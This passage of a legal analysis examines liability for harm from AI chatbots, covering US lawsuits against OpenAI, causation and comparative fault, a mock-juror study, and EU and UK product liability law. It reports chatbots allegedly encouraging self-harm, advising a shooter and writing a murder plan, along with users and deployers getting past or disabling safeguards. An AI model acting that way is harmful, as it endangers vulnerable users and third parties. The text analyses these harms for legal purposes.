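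In *Raine*, OpenAI relies on its terms, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Metz, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*).

Edelson's answer is strong if ChatGPT encouraged the conduct that OpenAI calls misuse. A rule against self-harm is also weak evidence that self-harm was unforeseeable, because a company writes such a rule when it expects some users to break it. The terms would help OpenAI more if it had enforced them, for example by checking ages or closing accounts after repeated violations.

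OpenAI also says in its filing that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. This may support an argument that other things caused his death, but it also means ChatGPT had information suggesting he had few other sources of help.

### Would it have happened anyway?

In California, a defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The California Supreme Court adopted this wording for jury instructions in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), after jurors given the older phrase "proximate cause" found that adults had been careless but were not responsible for a boy's drowning. Under the usual instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims against OpenAI to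 depend on causation.

A provider can therefore argue that the user would have found the same information with a search engine. Take the safeguard that had a 75% chance of preventing Neil's harmful reply. If there was a chance *q* that he would have found a substitute elsewhere and hurt himself anyway, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the injury is

75% × (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 20%, the result is 60% and Neil can win, but if *q* is 40%, the result is 45% and he loses. He can win only if *q* is below one third.

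The argument that the user could have found the same information elsewhere is strongest when the user wanted a single fact, such as a building's opening hours. It is much weaker when the model encouraged the user, because search results do not adapt to a person's fears over weeks of conversation. According to Courthouse News, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that the killings in Connecticut would not have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. OpenAI could not rebut that allegation by showing that the same facts were available on a website.

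Alder might argue instead that another company's model would also have encouraged Neil. Neil's test of Birch's model helps him here, since that model directed the user to help in seventeen of twenty runs. If every rival's model would have encouraged him, the ordinary causation test would favor Alder, and each careless company could defend itself by pointing to the others. When two fires merge and either would have burned down the house, courts avoid this result by treating both as causes. But a model that Neil never opened differs from the second fire because it did nothing. Neil's best reply is factual, since a jury may doubt that a man in his condition would have downloaded another app and confided in it for weeks.

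The answer also depends on which precaution the plaintiff says was missing. A user who is refused can try another model, but doing so would not undo a report to the police.

### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the chain of causation. They made exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does, or when the defendant's carelessness caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added that someone who deliberately causes serious distress can be liable even if the victim could have resisted the impulse. The same reasoning applies to Neil, who survived.

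Alder's best California precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors had counseled a 24-year-old man who later killed himself, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counselors who were not therapists. Alder could argue that a chat model is, at most, another untrained counselor. But the pastors were accused of failing to help, whereas Alder's model encouraged Neil to hurt himself. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway similarly based the duty on the risk that the defendants had created.

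In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court accepted that words can cause a suicide. It upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to resume a suicide attempt he had broken off. That was a criminal case about a person who knew what she was doing, so it does not settle what duties a company has. But the boyfriend's hesitation made it easier to see what effect her words had, and Neil's lawyers would look for a similar hesitation in his transcript.

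If Neil was suicidal before he opened the app, Alder could still be liable for making him worse. His history matters because it raises the chance that he would have hurt himself even without the model. The Raines face the same problem with OpenAI's evidence about Adam's history.

### Crimes against other people

A company that carelessly made a crime easier can still be liable for the harm. If its conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime, the criminal's choice does not break the chain of causation. The harder question is usually whether the company had a duty to protect the victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant ordinarily has no duty to protect one person from another. The main exceptions are when the defendant has a special relationship with either person or helped create the danger.

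The best-known special relationship is the one in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, it refused to extend the duty to a county. The county had released a youth who threatened to kill a child in his neighborhood, and he killed one. He had not identified a particular child, so the county had nobody specific to warn.

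In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She also sued the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, and described ChatGPT as his co-conspirator (Claims Journal, 2026). Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on his weapon and on when and where he would find the most potential victims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026).

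In the motion it filed that autumn in one of the Florida suits, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360. Joshi told the court in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Joshi's suit combines two complaints that may require different duties. In one, according to PBS, she says ChatGPT should have had guardrails that alerted someone when the police might need to investigate. Florida law is not very favorable to that claim. In 1991, one of the state's appeals courts declined to require even a psychiatrist to warn a patient's likely victim, although a later statute requires psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police.

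Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner with the planning. An argument about the duty to warn does not defeat this claim, because Florida courts impose duties on those who create a risk. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the state's supreme court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a very drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. The clerk could see that the buyer was drunk, whereas Joshi has to show what OpenAI could have seen in Ikner's messages.

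**Tumbler Ridge.** OpenAI knew more in this case because it had banned the shooter's account eight months before the attack. Bond reports that the shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not discover until after the attack. British Columbia has also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

In a motion to dismiss that became public in December 2026, OpenAI denies that a chatbot's developer has a therapist's duty to warn. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After a series of such replies, the shooter complained about the new version and wrote about moving to other AI tools, and by OpenAI's count her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

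These figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT assisted the attack, although a few harmful answers could matter more than 1,800 refusals. They help less against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because the company could learn a great deal about what the user wanted from the requests it refused, and her move to other tools suggests that refusals alone would not have stopped her. Under *Thompson*, OpenAI can argue that it had nobody to warn because the threat was general. The plaintiffs would answer that it could have warned the police.

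They would also have to prove that a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia partly because the police, school officials and mental-health workers are there, where a California court cannot subpoena them (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argues that British Columbia's courts are best placed to decide issues of the province's own law and policy (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

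Judge Jacqueline Corley has ruled that the public may see most of the chat records in the court papers. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets a company report a life-threatening emergency to the authorities. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on OpenAI's argument about duty in either group of shooting cases.

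The facts that best support a duty to warn may be those alleged in the complaint Edelson PC filed for a woman stalked by an OpenAI user. According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated the man's account in August 2025, but an employee restored it even though his chats named people he was targeting. The woman reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did nothing more. The police arrested him in January 2026.

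If this is true, OpenAI knew who was in danger, which the county in *Thompson* did not. The woman is also suing for negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. But she does not have the man's chat records, so her claims about what OpenAI's employee saw still need proof.

Other suits do not depend on any duty to call the police. One from November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). That claim is about the answer itself, and the obvious safeguard would have been to refuse.

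### How courts divide the fault

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the plaintiff's percentage reduces the award. California uses this rule for both negligence and strict liability. Most states also bar plaintiffs from recovering anything if their share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A few, including North Carolina and Virginia, still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault by the plaintiff can defeat a negligence claim.

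States also differ on what happens when one defendant cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault, whereas under several liability each defendant pays only its own share.

Suppose Neil had used a companion app that a deployer built on Alder's model. His losses are $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 in pain and suffering. The jury finds Neil 20% at fault, the deployer 70% and Alder 10%. The deployer is bankrupt.

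| Rule | What Neil can collect from Alder |
|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Nothing |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $100,000 |
| Comparative fault, California's rule for negligence | $380,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $800,000 |

California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses but not for pain and suffering. Alder therefore pays 80% of $400,000 plus 10% of $600,000. Alder's bill varies eightfold depending on the rule, even among the states where Neil recovers something.

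Some courts do not count a suicidal act as the victim's fault when the defendant's job was to prevent it. New Jersey's highest court took this view in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a case about a hospital patient who jumped from a window. Neil could argue that a safeguard against self-harm is also meant to prevent such acts, but a chat app takes on much less responsibility for its users than a hospital does for its patients.

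The division of fault can matter even more after a shooting. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court let a jury assign 75% of the fault to a man who attacked a customer outside a bar, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer, which greatly reduced what the bar owed for pain and suffering. Florida's supreme court rejected this approach in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman shot a shopper in a store's parking lot, and did not let the careless businesses reduce their share by blaming the gunman. If OpenAI were found careless in the campus shooting, it could therefore owe far more under Florida law than under California's.

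### When someone removes the safeguards

A user who deliberately defeats a safeguard weakens his own claim, but not necessarily the claim of a stranger he hurts. The effort it took is important evidence of whether the provider acted reasonably. If users often get past a safeguard without special skill, it may never have been adequate, but if an expert needed weeks, the provider can argue that it took reasonable care. A person in crisis who keeps pressing after a refusal also deserves different treatment from a criminal who sets out to defeat the safeguard, because the safeguard exists partly to protect the person in crisis.

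New York gives manufacturers a strong defense when someone else alters their product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder with a missing guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

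*Robinson* suits a closed release less well, because Alder keeps control of its model after release, unlike the maker of a molding machine. The defense is more useful when a deployer alters the model. If the deployer turned off Alder's crisis filter and trained the model to be more affectionate, the experts could run Neil's conversation on both versions. If only the altered version gave a harmful reply, that would suggest the deployer's changes caused it. If both versions encouraged him, Alder would remain responsible for the fault in the model it supplied. Alder could also be liable if it sold the deployer a setting that switched off the filter and knew that the app was for lonely people.

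Hilbert would divide responsibility by tracing each party's choices. The developer would be responsible for the model's basic tendencies and known failures, while the deployer's responsibility would depend on its instructions, safeguards and choice of audience. He would give more weight to specific choices with foreseeable results. This method would help a jury identify the relevant choices, but it doesn't produce percentages of responsibility, and Hilbert acknowledges that the shares are still unsettled when many parties build one system. A provider and a deployer can agree in advance how to split the cost, but their contract does not limit what Neil can claim.

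A provider that releases open weights can expect some people to remove the safeguards. Under *Robinson*, an injured person would have trouble arguing that the altered model is the provider's defective product. A negligence claim over the decision to publish the weights avoids that problem, because the risk of misuse is what would make the decision careless. The main obstacle is then causation, since the attacker could have used other weights if equally capable ones were already available. The provider of the first open model with a dangerous ability is therefore much more exposed to liability than providers that release similar models later.

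### How mock jurors share out the blame

A jury cannot assign fault to a language model, because a model is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame instead, using a November 2026 experiment with 199 American participants from an online research platform. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

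Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and its deployer. The researchers then told them that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it among the other three. In the last round, participants learned rules like those in the table above and saw how their percentages affected what each party would pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. When they could no longer blame it, the deployer often did not absorb all of that blame, and the victim's or the user's share rose in 71 of 97 answers (73%). Much of this happened because participants divided the system's share among the other three in proportion to the blame each already had. For example, one participant began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the system, then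 moved to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. After allowing for this rescaling, the researchers still found blame moving toward the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This part of the experiment had no comparison group, so some of the movement may have come from asking people the same question twice.

In the weight-loss case, a man with kidney problems followed a plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system, but ignored its advice to see a doctor. On average, participants gave him 64% of the fault, which would leave him with no compensation in a state with a 50% bar. But the researchers had written the case so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm, which makes it a poor guide to a case like Neil's.

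Learning about a rule with a cutoff rarely changed the result. Of 258 answers, 10 crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned rules without one. Across all the rules combined, a cutoff made an outcome favorable to the victim an estimated 3.9 percentage points more likely, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

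Real verdicts offer some support for that small effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so ended the claim. But those states may differ in other ways. The participants in the experiment read a paragraph, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and decided alone. None of their cases involved a suicide or a shooting, and a real judge could tell jurors that a company is responsible for defects in its own product. So the experiment is better evidence that some jurors will want to blame the model than of the percentages of fault they would assign to Neil and Alder after a trial.

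## How would European and British courts decide?

If Neil lived in Vilnius or Leeds, a judge rather than a jury would divide the fault between him and Alder. Judges there decide the facts as well as the law and give written reasons, so one ruling on a chat model could guide later courts better than an American verdict does. The law also differs. The European Union has just rewritten its product liability rules with software in mind, while Britain still relies on a 1987 statute that probably does not cover an app like Alder's.

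### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, as an earlier directive had done since 1985. A directive requires EU member states to change their national laws, which may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive except on a few points. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to make these changes, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market on or after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

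Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed laws to implement the directive, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, Neil would have to rely on the old national law in a state that missed the deadline. Judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

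Alder might also argue that a model it launched in November 2026 stays under the old rules permanently. EU guidance treats each unit of a physical product as placed on the market separately, even if the design is old. It is less clear how this applies to a hosted model, since nobody receives a copy. But a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. Replacing the model behind the app with a more capable one would probably be a substantial modification if it created risks that Alder's original assessment had not foreseen.

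Software is a product under the directive, even if the manufacturer runs it on its own servers. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If Alder gave away its weights on those terms and a deployer built a companion app on them, an injured user could sue the deployer but not Alder. The exception would not apply if Alder charged for the weights. A free release meant to attract customers to a paid service would be a harder case.

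### What safety is the public entitled to expect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The phrase resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but judges ask what the public at large is entitled to, whatever users actually expect. They must consider all the circumstances. Of the nine that the directive lists, these matter most for a chat model:

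- its design and how the company presented it;
- its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some kinds of misuse;
- its ability to keep learning or gain new features;
- when it left the manufacturer's control, if it ever did;
- safety requirements, and any recall or similar step by the company or the authorities;
- the specific needs of the people it is meant for.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, answer two arguments Alder is likely to make. Under them, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

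A claimant does not have to propose a safer design, but judges may well ask about one. In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case under the 1985 directive about a driver who suffered a stroke when his car's side airbags went off without a collision. The court considered whether a safer design had been technically possible and reasonable when the manufacturer sold the car.

Under the directive, a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" is on the market. The 1985 version of this rule mentioned only better products that appeared later, but the new one also covers updates and products already on sale. Neil therefore cannot win just by showing that Birch's model stopped the conversation in seventeen of twenty runs. He can still offer the result as one of the circumstances for the court to consider, and it would carry more weight if most competing apps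 did the same, because the public could then reasonably expect it.

The same limit applies to Alder's own later fixes. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule that keeps evidence of many later fixes from a jury. A judge must take a company's safety recall into account, but cannot presume a defect from it.

### Disclosure and presumptions

In many European countries, parties have much less power to demand each other's files than in American discovery. But under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. Neil's transcript would probably be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require Alder to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which could mean a summary of its tests instead of thousands of raw logs. Reed Smith adds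 that messages to in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so Alder could not always keep a damaging test report secret by sending it to its legal department.

The right applies only against the defendant. National law decides whether Neil can get anything from Birch.

Neil must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But the court presumes that the product was defective if Alder fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Encouraging a suicidal user to hurt himself seems nearly as obvious, but a mistaken diagnosis would not be. Once Neil has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically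 cause harm of that kind.

Another presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty and add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. Alder can rebut any of these presumptions.

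This could decide a close case. A safeguard with a 75% chance of preventing Neil's harmful reply satisfies the American standard of "more likely than not", but it might not be enough in some European courts, which normally require a high degree of probability. It probably would be enough under the presumption for complex cases. A claim based on a safeguard with a 33% chance would probably fail everywhere. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding terms than the directive for the difficulty a claimant must show, which may conflict with the ban on national variations.

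The presumptions are less useful if the model version Neil used no longer exists. Alder has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so if it deleted that version before Neil complained, he may get no presumption from its absence.

### Faults that appear after release

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Alder could not use this defense if the defect arose while the model was under its control and came from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A closed model stays under its provider's control as long as the provider can update it. The American dispute over whether to judge Alder's model as of January or June therefore matters much less in Europe.

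Alder could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What Alder itself knew is irrelevant. Research published after the launch can defeat this defense if Alder still controlled the model, and several groups have published evidence that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Because the defense covers only undiscoverable defects, it would not help a provider that had no good way to fix a known fault, although a judge might consider the lack of a fix when deciding what safety the public was entitled to expect. States can keep existing exceptions to the defense, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether.

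### Is a chatbot's answer information?

The directive leaves providers one promising argument, which comes from *Krone* (2021). A columnist in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the properties of the printed paper.

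The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 13 of the new directive that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Alder would argue that a chat reply is also text and harms people only if they read it and act on it. If a reply counted as the working of software, a newspaper publisher might be strictly liable for advice in its app that it could print on paper without that liability.

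Neil's lawyers would point out that the same recital names providers of AI systems as manufacturers and describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". Alder's model composes each reply as it runs, which is what people use it for, whereas a newspaper reproduces what its columnist wrote. The recitals also treat the traffic data supplied to a navigation system as a component of the product, so the directive covers some information given to users. The articles define software as a product, with no exception for the text it produces, and recitals can help to interpret the articles but not override them.

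Suppose a model had given the horseradish advice. If it accurately quoted the newspaper's mistake, the case would be close to *Krone*. If the article said minutes and the model changed this to hours, the software failed at the task the user gave it, and strict liability seems appropriate. If the model invented the remedy without any source, a court could plausibly treat the case as either inaccurate information, as in *Krone*, or a software failure.

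Neil has the better argument on these facts. Encouragement to hurt himself gave him no information, and his complaint is partly about a filter and a cutoff, which are ordinary software functions. But the Court of Justice has not decided how the new directive applies to a chatbot's words, and the first national court to face the question may well refer it to the Court of Justice.

### Harms left to national law

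The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Neil's physical injury | Yes |
| A child's severe distress after sexualized messages | Only if it is medically recognized damage to psychological health |
| An AI agent's deletion of a family's photographs | Yes, but there may be no loss if the family has a backup |
| An AI agent's deletion of a company's customer records | No |
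| Fraud by a sales agent built on a model | No, if the customer lost only money |
| A false accusation of embezzlement | No, if it harmed only the person's reputation |

People who suffer the excluded harms have to sue under other national laws, most of which require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

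The result will differ by country. French law allows compensation for financial loss caused by any fault, while Germany's main negligence provision covers harm to life, health, property and similar rights, but not purely financial loss. A customer defrauded by the sales agent may therefore have a better claim against a careless provider in France than in Germany.

### The AI Act as evidence

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI, but it does not give injured people a right to damages. *AI and the Law* (2025), a British discussion paper, explains that the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that a code of practice gives guidance on meeting them. Most providers must document how they trained and tested a model, including the test results. Providers of the most powerful models must also run tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour,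 reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

Because of these duties, Neil knows which documents to ask for, and Alder would find it hard to claim that it kept no test records. If Alder was required to test for a danger and did not, Neil could cite that failure as evidence of carelessness in a claim based on fault.

A breach probably would not also create the presumption of a defect. The broken rule must be a product safety requirement meant to protect against the harm that occurred, and a duty to keep a technical file is unlikely to qualify. The duty to reduce systemic risks is more likely to qualify because these include risks to public health. Alder would argue that a systemic risk is one that can spread widely, and that the duty was not written to protect an individual user. Complying with the AI Act would excuse Alder from liability only if obeying a legal requirement caused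 the defect.

### Britain and the artificial hips

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 brought the old European directive into British law and remained in force after Brexit. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act covers goods and electricity. According to *AI liability*, an article on English law by the law firm A&O Shearman, the Act will generally apply to AI only as part of a physical product, not to AI supplied purely as software or as a service.

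English decisions under the Act still show how a judge might compare Alder's model with Birch's. In *Wilkes v. DePuy* (2016), the steel shaft of a man's artificial hip broke three years after his operation. Mr Justice Hickinbottom found no defect. He held that safety is relative, since no medical product is free of risk, and that a judge may consider a product's benefits, its regulatory approval and whether a safer design was practicable. A claimant does not have to prove that a safer design existed.

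In *Gee v. DePuy* (2018), more than 300 people sued over metal-on-metal hip implants, some of which had shed debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews compared the implant's risk of early failure with that of other hip implants available when it came on the market. The claimants lost because they could not prove that its risk was materially greater. The judge was cautious about later statistics, partly because surgeons who had heard warnings about metal hips had become quicker to replace them.

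Under this approach, Neil would need to compare Alder's model with a range of similar ones, because Birch might be unusually safe. Complaint figures could mislead a judge, just as the hip statistics might have, because people are more likely to report a bad reply from a model that has been in the news.

### The UK taskforce's statement

Without strict liability, most British claims over chatbots will depend on contract or negligence. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how these apply. It is the final legal statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of judges and lawyers, and was published in July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential.

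The taskforce concluded that English law needs no special liability regime for AI. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable when a system acting autonomously causes harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

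The second category makes sense when a deployer uses a model in a hospital without checking that it is suitable, but it should not let a provider avoid a duty by failing to test an obvious use of its own app. Alder offered its model directly to the public and knew that people in distress would write to it, so Neil's use was plainly foreseeable.

The taskforce compares AI developers to knife makers when users deliberately misuse a system, since knife makers are not generally liable for stabbings. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes exceptions for AI that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, and for misuse that the company could and should have prevented. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for an exception to apply. A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison holds for models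 whose misuse could cause far more widespread damage. The second exception could help the victims of a shooting if the company had already flagged the attacker's account.

To test causation, the taskforce suggests experiments that compare different inputs or guardrails, like replaying Neil's conversation with and without a filter. A judge may also draw inferences in the claimant's favor if the company failed to keep the relevant records. When several careless parties caused one injury, showing that each made a material contribution may be enough to prove causation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). That could help someone hurt by both a careless provider and a careless deployer.

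Others are less confident that existing law is adequate. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, objected to the draft statement because a system's newly learned behavior might break the chain of causation and leave injured people without redress. Under the final statement, liability for autonomous acts is the likely result, which partly addresses this objection. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems, since those companies are often less able to prevent harm.

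### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, is more critical of the 1987 Act than the taskforce is of the common law. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as no longer fit for purpose, partly because of AI. In October 2026 the Commission provisionally proposed that the Act should cover software and AI systems however companies supply them, as well as design features of social media. Its *Product liability* page also lists a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, and a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm.

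These proposals would bring Britain much closer to the EU. The consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law.

### Neil's case in Vilnius and Leeds

Suppose Alder launches its model in Lithuania in January 2027 and Neil injures himself in June. The model is a product, and his injury is covered. Alder's terms of use cannot exclude its liability. Neil can use the transcript to get an order for Alder's test results, then argue that the reply was an obvious malfunction. If the judge agrees, Alder has to prove that its model was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. The crisis messages would not be enough, since a warning cannot make a defective product safe. Neil's decision to keep typing might reduce his award if the judge considers it his fault. Birch's test would support his case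 but not decide it. His main risk is that the Court of Justice extends *Krone* to a chatbot's words.

If a deployer had supplied the app and gone bankrupt, Neil could collect his full award from Alder, provided Alder's model was defective and had made the app defective. Alder could not reduce its share by blaming the deployer, though it could in some American states.

In Leeds, Neil would probably have to prove negligence. His best evidence would be the unread alert, because it shows a careless act without comparing models. Birch's cutoff would help show what a reasonable company could have done. Alder could argue that Neil's own act broke the chain of causation, but in *Corr v. IBC Vehicles* (2008) Britain's highest court held an employer liable for the suicide of a man whose workplace accident had left him severely depressed. Neil would have to show that the model caused or worsened his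 condition, or that Alder had taken on a duty to protect him from himself.

If Neil paid for the app, he could also sue Alder for breach of contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, which can include safety, and the consumer does not have to prove carelessness. Alder would reply that it sold a service, for which the Act requires only reasonable care and skill. If the judge accepted that, Neil would again have to prove negligence, and any reform that follows the Law Commission's report would almost certainly come too late for him.
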